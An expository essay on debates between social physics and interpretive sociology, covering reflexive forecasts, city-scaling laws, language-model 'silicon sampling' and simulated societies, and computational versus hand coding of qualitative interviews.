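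But people who can undo a regularity may not do so, either because they don't care about it or because they can't act together. Residents of a city who had all read Schelling might still separate, moving one by one, since nobody can prevent the separation alone. Some regularities also persist after people learn about them because they depend on bodies more than on beliefs. *Social Physics* points out that very dense crowds move rather like grains of sand, and that engineers have used such models to plan emergency exits. People in such a crowd still block each other's way even if they know the model. Törnberg and Uitermark accept that physical laws apply to people in this way, but their argument is about nations, markets and religions, which exist only because people believe in them.

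Feedback can also be part of a model, as Marres (2026) notes in *Social Physics, or the Interpretative Turn?*, an introduction to a debate among sociologists. Suppose that 90 per cent of a town would go to the beach if nobody expected a crowd, and that every two percentage points in the official forecast persuade one per cent of the town to stay at home. The share that goes, *a*, then depends on the published forecast, *f*:

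a = 90 − 0.5f

An official who ignores the reaction and publishes 90 will see only 45 per cent turn up. She can instead look for a forecast that will still be right after people have read it. Setting *a* equal to *f* gives 60, and if she publishes 60, then 90 − 30 = 60 per cent will go. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that such a forecast exists under fairly general conditions, mainly that a small change in the forecast produces only a small change in what people do.

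The equation assumes that people will keep reacting in the same way. If they work out that the official has already allowed for their reaction, the 0.5 may change. A modeller could add an equation for that, and another for how people respond to it, but she can include only responses she has thought of. Nobody modelling Twitter in its first months could have included a variable for retweets, because users had not yet invented them. Understanding the people involved may help most here, since an ethnographer among those users might have noticed the habit before Twitter added a retweet button whose clicks could be counted.

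The argument from reflexivity therefore refutes any claim that a social law must hold forever, whatever people learn about it. It does not rule out regularities that hold for some people for some time, including regularities in how people react to forecasts. *Social Physics* requires only regularities of this limited kind, and lists the effect of predictions on behaviour among its unsolved problems. How long such regularities last and how far they extend is still in dispute, and researchers need evidence about each case to find out.

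### Pardo-Guerra's three limits

Pardo-Guerra takes a similar view of machine learning, which he considers a valuable new instrument but not a revolution. He describes three limits that he thinks more data and better algorithms cannot remove.

He begins by arguing that social classifications are unstable. No "classometer" measures social class as a scale measures weight. Researchers have to rely on signs such as income, food and taste in films, which change over time and between countries. British and American censuses classify race differently, so a model trained on one would carry its categories over to the other. This is a good reason not to generalise about "race" from one country's data, but it applies equally to surveys and matters less to a study of one country in one decade.

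He also argues that data and claims are indexical, meaning that their meaning depends on their circumstances, as the meaning of "here" depends on who says it and where. This affects machine learning from the moment people label the training data. A program that learns to recognise emotions in voices needs thousands of labelled recordings and counts as accurate if it agrees with the labels, so it cannot correct a labeller's mistaken idea of what anger sounds like. Adding recordings from more places gives researchers more circumstances to understand. This is a strong argument against the view, suggested by Anderson's essay, that large datasets make interpretation unnecessary. It is not an objection to researchers who already check their labels against what people meant, and Pardo-Guerra himself says that all quantitative work is ultimately interpretive.

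The last limit Pardo-Guerra identifies is that knowledge is more than information. The engineer Claude Shannon defined information in 1948 without reference to what a message means. Pardo-Guerra adopts the view that knowledge is something a community shares and has tested against what it already accepts. A program can find patterns, but they become knowledge only when people have made sense of them together. This limit is partly a matter of definition. If knowledge requires a community, a sociologist working alone cannot produce it either, so the argument does not show that a program's findings are worth less than hers before anyone has discussed either.

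Pardo-Guerra says he would change his mind if computational analysis produced new concepts that theorists find useful, research communities could judge its claims, and someone connected the patterns it finds to mechanisms that explain them. Agent-based modelling is an attempt at the last of these, because the modeller starts with a mechanism and works out what pattern it would produce.

### The modellers' case

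Defenders of simple models reply that critics often judge the models by their predictions when they were built for other purposes. Joshua Epstein's "Why Model?" (2008) lists sixteen reasons other than prediction for building a model. A model can explain something it cannot forecast, as plate tectonics explains earthquakes without giving their dates. It can also show which data are worth collecting, or reveal that an apparently simple process has surprising results. Epstein adds that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already using a model, but with hidden assumptions. Writing the assumptions down lets other people object to them.

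Schelling's model works well as a thought experiment that brings one mechanism into view. Törnberg and Uitermark value it for this and want such models to support interpretation, but they object to treating it as a description of a real city such as Chicago. Another advantage of models is that other researchers can rerun them, which is much harder to do with an argument made only in words. In the dispute over gradual preferences, van de Rijt and colleagues reran Bruch and Mare's model and found what they believed was a mistake.

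Research on the size of cities offers regularities as well as thought experiments. West, Luís Bettencourt and their colleagues reported in 2007 that many features of a city follow a formula of the form

Y = Y₀ × N^β

where N is the population, Y is a total such as wages or the length of roads, and Y₀ is a constant. For wages and patents β tends to be above 1, often around 1.15. A city twice as large then has 2^1.15, or about 2.2, times the total, which is about 11 per cent more per person. For roads and cables β tends to be around 0.85, so the larger city needs about 10 per cent less of them per person.

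This is close to what Comte meant by a law, since it describes how two quantities are related without giving a cause. *Social Physics* counts such results among the field's achievements, but warns that they depend on where researchers draw a city's boundary and that an exponent summarises a pattern without explaining it. Higher wages might come from more meetings between people with ideas, or from ambitious people moving to large cities. The formula is consistent with both explanations, and neither covers what moving to a large city meant to the people who did so.

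Modellers now plan to include reflexivity in what they study. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) proposes six lines of research on societies in which people and AI systems affect one another: cooperation in mixed populations, the influence of machines on culture, the way language shapes decisions, what people delegate to machines, a comparison of how people and machines reach judgements, and how AI companies and regulators respond to each other. One of its examples is a loop much like Hacking's. When an algorithm classifies people, they may change the features it relies on, and its owners then have to retrain it.

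Simple agents are more realistic here than in Schelling's city, because some of the participants are simple programs. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which a few bots that behaved partly at random helped groups of people coordinate. But they acknowledge that people differ in how they see such machines, and that laws and norms change along with the people and machines they govern. They leave several questions open, including how to model those changes.

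## Language models in place of the people studied

Schelling's agents could count their neighbours but could not talk to them or explain why they moved. Language models can at least appear to do both. Researchers now prompt the models to answer surveys as a particular person or kind of person would, and sometimes put thousands of these simulated people together in a simulated society. If the simulations worked well enough, social scientists could study people's opinions without surveying them.

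### Making a simulated respondent

Suppose a polling company wants to know what American women in their thirties think about immigration. It gives a language model a profile ("You are a woman aged 34 living in the United States"), a question and a list of answers. The model assigns each answer a probability, and the company's software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same profile can produce different answers. The company repeats this with many profiles, chosen to match the makeup of the population, and counts the answers. To test the method, it compares these counts with a survey of real people.

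Researchers call the use of language models in place of human participants silicon sampling. Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced it in 2023, when they gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in the American National Election Studies. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports that the simulated and real answers correlated at .90 to .94.

Most later studies put each question to the model separately, so a simulated woman's answers may not fit together as one person's would. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, include a few of the respondent's earlier answers in each prompt so that later answers can depend on them.

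Some of the best results come from market research. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method in which the model writes a reaction to the idea of buying a product, and a program turns the text into a rating by comparing its embedding with those of reference statements. In 57 surveys about personal-care products, the simulated rankings reached about 90 per cent of the reliability of people taking the same survey twice. Results for whole countries were weaker. Adding the country's name to the prompts for a European survey raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from about zero to .52, which still leaves roughly three quarters of the variation between countries unexplained.

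### Simulations built from interviews

A demographic profile leaves out most of what distinguishes one person from another. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) therefore had an AI program interview 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each. The program asked for their life stories and views on society, and followed up on their answers. The participants also completed the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, questionnaire and games, which showed how consistent their answers were.

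The researchers then gave a language model each person's transcript and told it to answer as that person. In the original study, these agents matched people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own, a figure that later papers such as *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) still quote. A revised version, which uses the model Claude Opus 5.5, makes it easier to judge how good that is:

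| Source of the answers | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving everyone the most common answer would score 59.3/79.5, or 75 per cent, on the same measure that gave the 85 per cent, even though it ignores all differences between people. The model with only demographic facts did barely better. With the interview, it got about halfway from the most common answer's score to people's own consistency, and with both the interview and the survey, about two thirds of the way. That is a substantial improvement, but smaller than the 85 per cent figure suggests.

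The interviews helped mainly by supplying facts. When Park and colleagues replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 per cent, and with a random fifth of each transcript it was still 67.1 per cent. The transcript contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and the model could infer the answer to about four in ten, for example that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Such inferences are sensible but far from thick description, and a test that counts matching answers could not measure a deeper understanding of what someone meant.

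In the economic games, the interviews did not improve the simulations, which predicted each person's choices no better than the average choice did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

### Answers that vary too little

A method can predict individuals' answers fairly well and still misrepresent the population. If 60 per cent of a group support a policy, a model that predicts "support" for every member will be right 60 per cent of the time but will put the group's support at 100 per cent. Sampling answers from the model's probabilities solves this only if those probabilities are accurate.

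In 2025, Boelaert and colleagues found that language models' answers to opinion polls varied too little, and that their errors differed unpredictably from topic to topic. Park and colleagues found the same lack of variation in simulations based on demographic facts. The standard deviation of the simulated answers was 70 per cent of the real figure, and rose to 87 per cent when the simulations drew on interviews and surveys. The simulated people were also too consistent politically. The average correlation between their attitudes and their ideology was .57, against .26 for the real participants, and adding the interviews and surveys reduced it to .38.

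Using a Taiwanese election survey, Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, found low variation in ordinary statistical models as well as in language models. The language models predicted 52 per cent of answers correctly, within six percentage points of a model trained on other respondents to the same survey. But their accuracy ranged from 67 per cent on partisan attitudes to 23 per cent on sovereignty.

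Simulated people can be unrealistic even when their answers add up to the right totals for every question. Suppose that half of a town goes to church and opposes abortion, and the other half does neither. A simulation in which the churchgoing half supports abortion and the other half opposes it would get both totals right, but none of its residents would have the same combination of answers as a real one.

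Kumagae and Kaneko's test detects this kind of error. For each real person, they find the simulated respondent whose full set of answers is closest, and measure the distance. They do the same with the closest other real person, and compare the two:

coverage gap = distance to simulated respondents / distance to other people

Each distance is the 95th percentile, which focuses on the people the simulation represents worst. A score of 1 means the simulated respondents match as well as another sample of people would. If the first distance is 0.30 and the second is 0.25, the score is 1.2.

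The test covered six models, including gpt-5.4-nano and Llama-3.3-70B, on 100 questions from each of two American surveys. The models scored 1.20 to 1.28 on one survey and 1.28 to 1.37 on the other, where lower is better. A simple program that drew each answer from the real totals, ignoring all connections between a person's answers, scored 1.16 and 1.25, better than every language model in the main test. Access to the real totals gave the program an advantage, but a language model that reproduced how people's opinions go together should still do at least as well.

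### Flattened groups

Too little variation in a model's answers matters most when the model stands in for a group whose members are already easy to stereotype. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson argued in 2025 that the way models are trained makes this likely. Online text rarely records who wrote it, so a model asked to answer as a blind person may draw on what sighted people write about blindness. Training also rewards the most likely answer, which tends to hide disagreement within the group. They compared models' answers with those of people from 16 demographic groups and found evidence of both problems.

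In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Smith and his colleagues at the Pew Research Center simulated individual people and found that the synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a study in Singapore in which simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian profiles, and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. The groups that are hardest to recruit for a real survey may therefore be among the hardest to simulate accurately.

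More information about each person removes part of this inequality. In Park and colleagues' study, the gap in accuracy between political groups was 7.9 percentage points with demographic facts and 5.2 points with interviews and surveys. People from those groups also differed by 5.2 points in how consistently they repeated their own answers.

### Newer models

The survey company Verasight tested simulated respondents in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result. The simulated respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by up to 12.8 points on questions that pollsters ask less often. Using newer models or adding live news did not help. Increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. In a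 real poll, ten times as many respondents would cut the random error by about two thirds, but a larger sample cannot correct a mistake that all the simulated respondents share.

Verasight's simulation made Democrats and Republicans too similar, whereas Park and colleagues' made people's views too partisan. A correction that works for one simulation may therefore not work for another.

Other comparisons are more favourable to newer or larger models. Kumagae and Kaneko found that gpt-5.4 and gemini-3.1-pro-preview, the strongest models they tried, could achieve a coverage gap close to or below that of the program that drew answers independently. But no model they tested did as well as a second program, which also copied how often pairs of answers occur together in the real data. Park and colleagues found that the older GPT-4o gave more varied answers than Claude Opus 5.5 when each had only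 demographic facts, but on some other measures it gained less from interviews and surveys.

The information a model is given about a person seems to matter more than the choice of model. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, matched 69.0 per cent of survey answers when given both the interview and the survey, while Claude Opus 5.5 matched 60.4 per cent when given only demographic facts.

### Centaur

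*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The researchers wrote out 160 experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. In some experiments, participants chose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards and learned from the results. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and what had happened so far, and called the result Centaur.

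Centaur was tested on people whose data had been kept out of its training. A model's error on each choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the choice the person actually made. Centaur's average error was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models psychologists had designed for particular experiments and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Since e^−0.44 is about 0.64, Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of 64 per cent, while the psychologists' models gave it 57 per cent. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments compared.

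It also worked on new versions of familiar tasks. When a story about magic carpets replaced one about spaceships, its error was 0.51, against 0.61 for the specialised model. On logic questions, a subject Binz and colleagues had left out of the training, its error was 1.65, against 1.92 for Llama. But if the questions had five options, as those in law school admission tests usually do, giving each option the same probability would produce a slightly lower error of ln 5, or 1.61.

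Centaur therefore passes the kind of test that Watts wanted explanations to pass, but it is unclear what it explains. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) praises the dataset but calls Centaur a step towards a "unified model of behavior" without cognition. Modelling behaviour without cognition repeats the behaviourist reduction, this time within the psychology of thought. A theory of the mind should rule some things out. For example, no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur could reproduce data from imaginary people whose memories worked that way.

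Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether the model understood the experiments. On four tasks, they replaced the instructions with an order to always choose the letter J. Centaur did not follow the order and still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models did. On two of the tasks, it did so even when given only the sequence of earlier choices, with no description of the experiment. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices in regular ways, and Centaur had apparently learned those patterns. But it predicted choices best with the original text, so it was using some of the context. Liu and Ding do not think their results invalidate the general approach.

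Critics quoted by Science (2025) objected that Centaur could remember far more digits than people can and respond at superhuman speed. Even so, psychologists could use it to improve their theories. If it correctly predicts a choice that a theory gets wrong, the data contain a regularity that the theory has missed, though researchers would have to find the explanation themselves.

### Simulated societies

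Other researchers let language models interact. *Generative Agents* (2023) placed 25 of them in a virtual town called Smallville. Each agent began with a paragraph about its identity, stored its experiences as text, drew conclusions from them and planned its day. One agent was planning a Valentine's Day party and another was running for mayor. After two days of game time, the researchers interviewed all 25 to see how far news of the party and the candidacy had spread. They also checked the agents' 453 claims to know one another and found that only 6 were made up. *Conditional Endorsement* cites later work on a universal basic income in a society of more than 10,000 agents.

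A language agent will give a reason for its behaviour if the modeller asks, but the process that produced the behaviour is spread over billions of parameters. The reason may describe that process no better than the model's account of carrying the 1 described how it added. Burrell's mismatch therefore now applies to a kind of model whose main advantage was that people could follow it.

Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg argued in a 2025 review that validation is the central problem for these simulations. Readers use common sense to judge whether a simulated conversation is believable, but a believable conversation can still differ from what people in that situation would have said. To test a claim about how rumours spread, a researcher would have to compare the simulation with the spread of real rumours.

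One successful comparison of a model's answers with people's would not justify using the model in place of people in other studies. In *The Science of Quantitative Social Science in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Argyle, Busby and Gubler, who helped found silicon sampling, point out that different models, and even the same commercial model at different times, produce answers by different processes. They conclude that researchers must justify substituting a model's output for people's answers "every single time".

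Validation is even harder because language models' training data includes social science. If simulated residents separate by race, the model may be reproducing how people behave or repeating textbook accounts of Schelling's segregation model. A simulation that reproduces a famous finding is therefore weak evidence for it. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warns that agents may also replay real events from their training data, and may grow more alike over long simulations.

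In one experiment in Park and colleagues' study, the real participants showed almost no effect, but simulations based on demographic facts produced a significant one. It is hard to tell whether the model was repeating the literature or simply exaggerating, as it did in the other experiments. Researchers can avoid the first possibility by recording a simulation's predictions before anyone has collected the human answers. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) uses this kind of preregistered test.

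A model may not reproduce the results of an experiment even if its training data describes them. In a game that economists published in 2012, two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, and anyone who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, and one who expects the other to reason that way should ask for 18. The answers show how many steps ahead people think. *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (2025) reports that nearly all the advanced methods it tested failed to match the pattern of human answers.

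### Language as social action

Some interpretive researchers nevertheless see an opportunity. In *Is Language Social Action?*, Castelle (2026) points out that agents in older social simulations could trade, cooperate or move house but never spoke. Their designers treated action as a choice from a short list. In The Sims, the computer game that inspired Smallville, characters have needs such as hunger, stored as numbers that fall over time, and choose nearby objects to satisfy those needs. A language agent instead builds each action word by word from a vocabulary of about 100,000 words and parts of words, and responds to what others have said.

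Linguistic anthropologists have long held that people do things by speaking, for example when they invite, insult or promise. Castelle thinks language agents may support this view, because a simulated town became more lifelike once its inhabitants acted through language. He says that sociologists can also learn from the agents' failures, and that the agents, unlike people, have no bodies and do not continually learn from their interactions.

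Geertz's wink illustrates the difference. Schelling's agents could not wink, but an agent in Smallville can write that it winks at a friend, and the friend can take the hint. The simulation starts with the meaningful act. However, the meaning comes from patterns in a vast collection of text, while an ethnographer wants to know what a wink means among the particular boys being studied, who may have a code that nobody has written down.

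Castelle leaves open whether the agents' behavior fully counts as social action. An invitation in Smallville works as an invitation, since other agents can remember it and turn up. It is less clear that an agent can be embarrassed when nobody comes, and a simulation without embarrassment would miss a good deal of social life.

Törnberg and Uitermark also welcome the change. They had criticised social physics for ignoring what makes people themselves hard to understand, and they think generative AI may force modellers to deal with meaning and reflexivity. But they warn that it does nothing to help modellers understand power, institutions and inequality, and may make their understanding worse. For example, agents can discuss rent, but no landlord can evict them unless the modeller includes one.

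Marres notes that other scholars have also seen AI as a chance to renew interpretive social science. That hope does not depend on simulated people being accurate substitutes for real ones. For example, a strange conversation between agents could help a researcher notice one of her own assumptions, and she could then check whether real people share it.

### Cheap and costly errors

How accurate a simulation has to be depends on what happens when it is wrong. A simulated respondent might misunderstand "How often do you see your family?" because it is unclear whether a video call counts. The researcher can then reword the question before she sends it to people. If people would have understood the original wording, she has wasted a few minutes. If the simulation missed a real problem, she may still find it when she tries the question on a few people.

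Some errors matter even when simulations are used only to plan a study. Researchers often need an estimate of an effect's size to decide how many people to recruit. A common rule is that a two-group experiment needs about 16/*d*² people in each group, where *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. If the true effect is 0.2, each group needs about 400 people. Park and colleagues' best simulations using Claude Opus 5.5 exaggerated effects by a median factor of 4.9. At that factor, an effect of 0.2 would appear to be 0.98, and researchers would recruit only about 17 people per group. An experiment that small would probably miss the effect.

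Simulations do the most harm when they replace fieldwork, because nobody then collects the evidence that would expose their mistakes. They are also likely to be least accurate for little-studied groups and new habits, where fieldwork is most valuable. Even the best simulations of individuals still depended on two-hour interviews with more than a thousand people. Park and colleagues say that automated interviews do not replace qualitative work.

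The Pew Research Center has decided not to publish simulated opinion. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, writes that "real people, not machines, answer our surveys". The center accepts that AI may become better at imitating people's answers, but holds that the point of polling is to ask real people for their views. This objection would still apply if models guessed people's opinions correctly, because those people would not have had the chance to give their opinions themselves.

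## Using computers to interpret texts and interviews

Many researchers now use computers to help work out what people meant in interviews. Interpretive researchers, who regard this kind of interpretation as their own work, disagree about how much of it a computer can do, and some want to keep language models out of it entirely.

### Coding an interview by hand

Suppose a sociologist is studying home care workers whose employer has given them a scheduling app. One worker says: "They send the list at six. I go to Mrs Hale first, whatever it says. Then the phone tells me I'm late, so I put that I'm in traffic."

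The sociologist might use grounded theory, a method for building a theory from the data instead of testing one chosen in advance. Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss published it in 1967. Carrie Friese (2026) explains in *Interpretivism and AI* that researchers code line by line, describing what people do. Here the codes might be "receiving the order of visits", "putting one client first" and "giving the app an excuse". Labels such as "scheduling" and "lateness" would name the topics but leave out what the worker does about them.

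The excuse puzzles the sociologist, so she writes a memo, a note for trying out ideas. The worker may be afraid of losing pay, or she may not consider the excuse a lie because she thinks nobody reads what she types. The sociologist joins the worker on a morning round and learns that Mrs Hale cannot get out of bed without help. Another worker says she always reports the real reason for a delay, and that her manager then rearranges her list.

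The sociologist now suspects that the first worker blames the traffic so that nobody will move Mrs Hale's visit. She renames the code "protecting the order of visits" and rereads her earlier interviews to see whether other workers do this by other means. She could not have chosen between these readings from the transcript alone. A word-counting program might have classified the passage under transport problems.

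Glaser and Strauss later disagreed about what coding is. Friese writes that Glaser saw it as a tool for discovering social processes, while Strauss saw it as a way of interpreting social life as action. This affects how anyone can check the result, because a second researcher can confirm a discovery by making it again, but two good interpretations of the same interview may differ.

### Computational grounded theory

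In *Computational Grounded Theory*, the American sociologist Laura Nelson (2020) argues that hand coding is hard to reproduce and too slow for large collections, and that readers have to trust that the quotations are typical. She proposes a version of grounded theory that other people can repeat. A computer first looks for patterns in the words. The researcher then reads the texts that best represent each pattern, and uses further computation to test whether the patterns hold throughout the collection.

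Nelson's example is the American women's movement, which scholars usually divide into a first wave that ended in 1920 and a second, with different politics, that began in 1964. She compared four organisations, one from Chicago and one from New York in each wave. These were Hull House and Heterodoxy in the first wave, and the Chicago Women's Liberation Union and Redstockings in the second. Their publications came to about a million words.

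To find distinctive words, she subtracted each word's share of one group's texts from its share of another's. In her illustration, which compares two 750-word documents, "suffrage" occurs 50 times in one and five times in the other, a difference of 6 percentage points (6.7% − 0.7%). "About" occurs 100 times in one and 95 times in the other, a difference of less than one point, so "suffrage" distinguishes the documents better even though it is the rarer word.

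She also ran topic models, which required her to choose the number of topics. With 20, the program combined car maintenance and sexually transmitted infections in one topic. With 50, it split Hull House's classes into three topics. She chose 40 because those topics made the most sense for her purposes, so even the first step depended on her judgement.

In the lists for both waves, the Chicago words were more concrete than the New York words, a difference Nelson had not noticed when she read the texts sentence by sentence. For example, words such as "Nixon" and "health" distinguished the Chicago union, while "oppression" and "consciousness" distinguished Redstockings.

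Nelson then read the ten most representative documents for each of the 12 leading topics, and some from the other topics. The Chicago groups identified practical needs and tried to meet them or get the city to do so. Hull House, for instance, had three shower baths in its basement and used its experience with them to argue for Chicago's first public bath-house. The New York groups started from individual women's experiences and drew general conclusions about society. Nelson also noticed that the New York texts seemed to name more individuals and the Chicago texts more organisations.

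For the last step, she used WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, to measure how general the words were. "Furniture" is seven steps from the most general term and "chair" is nine. She measured abstractness with people's ratings of almost 40,000 words, and used software to count names.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Generality of words | New York 1.1% higher on the scale |
| Abstractness of words | New York 6% higher on the scale |
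| Names in the New York texts | 2,775 individuals, 1,799 organisations |
| Names in the Chicago texts | 3,421 individuals, 5,567 organisations |

For comparison, a work by Kant on ethics and the Wikipedia page on Germany differed by 3 per cent in generality and 16 per cent in abstractness. The difference in names was larger, with individuals making up 61 per cent of the names in the New York texts and 38 per cent in the Chicago texts. Nelson concluded that the city mattered more than the period. In her view, women's groups in Chicago expected change to come through institutions, and those in New York through individuals who recognised what they had in common.

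The last step is weaker than an out-of-sample test, because Nelson measured abstractness in the same texts in which she had noticed it. She showed that a few striking words had not misled her, but not that other groups in the two cities differed in the same way. The Hull House texts also came from its bulletin, while the Heterodoxy texts were articles from a magazine, *The Masses*. A bulletin has to include concrete details, such as where clubs meet, whatever its publishers think about social change. Nelson could answer that a group's choice of what to publish is part of its politics, but to check this she would have to find out why the women of Heterodoxy wrote for a magazine.

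Anyone with the texts can rerun Nelson's calculations, though copyright limits what she can share. Readers can reproduce about 90 per cent of the analysis from her article's online repository, *computational grounded theory*. For the guided reading, they have to request the texts in their original order from her.

*Computational grounded theory revisited* (2022) objects to three assumptions behind the method: that the clusters a model finds are natural units of meaning, that researchers can understand texts without long immersion in them, and that indirect checks on the measurements are enough. The objection about immersion is weaker against Nelson's own study, since one person can read its roughly 1,000 pages, than against her claim that the method can handle collections of almost any size.

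### Measuring meaning and interpreting it

Friese objects to Nelson calling the method grounded theory. Nelson presents grounded theory as a way to "measure meaning", a description that Friese, whose doctoral supervisor had studied under Strauss, does not recognise. She points out that Nelson's article discusses content analysis, a separate method rooted in counting what texts contain, but not grounded theory's own coding. Nelson also wants to reduce the researcher's bias, whereas Friese's tradition asks researchers to examine how their position affects what they see, because they can't remove themselves from the world they study.

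She objects to researchers pursuing a new form of positivism "in the name of interpretivism". By positivism she means research that seeks general laws through measurement, and she does not think it is bad. She does not oppose counting either, and has used it herself to decide which of many academic texts to read closely. She partly blames qualitative researchers for the choice of label, because they have made "positivism" an insult that others understandably want to avoid. Marres summarises the danger as grounded theory "in name only".

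The confusion could affect the tools researchers use. According to Friese, the early developers of ATLAS.ti, a program for analysing interviews, consulted Strauss and built line-by-line coding and memos into it. The program now uses AI to suggest codes, and Friese asks whether its makers had measuring or interpreting in mind.

Nelson's study illustrates the difference between measurement and interpretation. Nelson measured the New York texts as 6 per cent more abstract, but the claim that their writers expected change to come through individual women's consciousness is an interpretation, which could be wrong even if the measurement were exact. Kant's ethics is more abstract than an encyclopaedia entry on Germany, but we can't infer from this how either writer expected society to change.

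But Nelson herself describes interpretation as a task that computers could not yet accomplish, and makes it a separate step. Measurement also helps her readers judge the interpretation. For example, the topic of the bath-house passage accounts for 28 per cent of Hull House's words, so readers know that she did not pick an unusual topic. Friese's argument is therefore a good reason to describe the method differently, but a much weaker reason to doubt its findings.

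Nelson has since moved closer to Friese's standard. In *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?* (2026), Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer ask for "technological reflexivity", in which researchers examine how a tool and their own use of it shape the analysis. They wrote the paper before Friese's essay came out, in response to people who oppose any use of generative AI in such research.

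### Language models as coders

A topic model returns lists of words, but a current language model can read the care worker's whole interview and propose codes in plain English. Ibrahim and colleagues describe several uses of these models that researchers tested in 2025. Than and colleagues looked for themes that become clear only from a whole document, Ibrahim and Voyer generated themes from a collection of texts, and Meng and colleagues checked whether human researchers had missed any themes.

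The usual way to test a coder, human or machine, is to compare its codes with someone else's. The percentage of matching decisions can be misleading, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of passages on which the two coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose the sociologist and a model each apply the code "protecting the order of visits" to 10 of 100 passages, but only four of those passages are the same. Both leave the code off 84 others, so they agree on 88 per cent of passages. By chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 of them. Kappa is therefore 0.06/0.18, or 0.33, which indicates much weaker agreement than the 88 per cent figure does.

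This is a sensible test when a code has a definition everyone should apply the same way, such as whether the speaker mentions a manager. It is less informative when readings can legitimately differ. One sociologist might code the care worker's excuse as resistance to surveillance, because she studies how employers control staff. Another, who studies families and care, might cite the same words and code it as loyalty to a client. A model that agreed with the first sociologist would score badly against the second, as would the first sociologist herself, although neither sociologist had made a mistake.

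High agreement can also hide a shared error. If the sociologist and the model both took the traffic literally, they would agree and both be wrong. A disagreement is therefore a reason to reread the passage or ask the worker before deciding who was mistaken.

Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, known for their method of reflexive thematic analysis, go further and "reject the notion that coding can ever be accurate" because coding is interpretation (quoted in Glessmer, 2026). The care worker's excuse supports them if they mean only that a passage can have several good readings. But some readings are worse than others, and after the morning round the sociologist had better grounds for her code than for "transport problems".

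Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a researcher analyse part of the material alone before comparing her reading with a model's. They also suggest asking the model for rival readings of a passage, or for cases that contradict a theme. These uses do not require the model to be right, because a researcher who knows the material well enough to reject an unconvincing alternative loses only the time it takes to do so.

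*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Data Analysis*, written for management researchers, is more sceptical. It reports significant shortcomings when language models analyse qualitative data, and warns of unacceptable risks if researchers adopt them uncritically. It also describes interpreting meaning as an inherently human capability. The shortcomings of particular models cannot establish that, because later models may not have them.

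Few researchers have tools made for this work. Beltoft and Galke (2025) write that those who want to use AI have little choice but to rely on general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, whose known faults include bias, opacity, results that others cannot reproduce, and poor privacy. Ibrahim and colleagues share many of these worries about commercial models and prefer open ones that researchers can run on their own computers, so that they don't have to send interviews to an outside company.

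### The open letter against generative AI

In December 2025, the journal *Qualitative Inquiry* published an open letter by Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*. It was supported by 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries. The letter calls generative AI "inappropriate in all phases of reflexive qualitative analysis", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*.

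Glessmer (2026) lists the letter's three reasons: generative AI cannot make meaning, qualitative research needs to be done by humans, and the technology does too much harm to the environment and to the workers who filter out toxic content. Jowsey and her co-authors acknowledge that the last reason is more ethical than methodological, but consider it connected to the others.

The claim that AI cannot make meaning could mean two things. It may mean that models misread interviews, which researchers can test, though the result may change with the next model. Or it may mean that a model's output, however good, is not interpretation because no person with a life and a point of view produced it. No test could refute this second claim, but it also gives no reason to expect worse findings from a researcher who takes up a model's suggestion and checks it.

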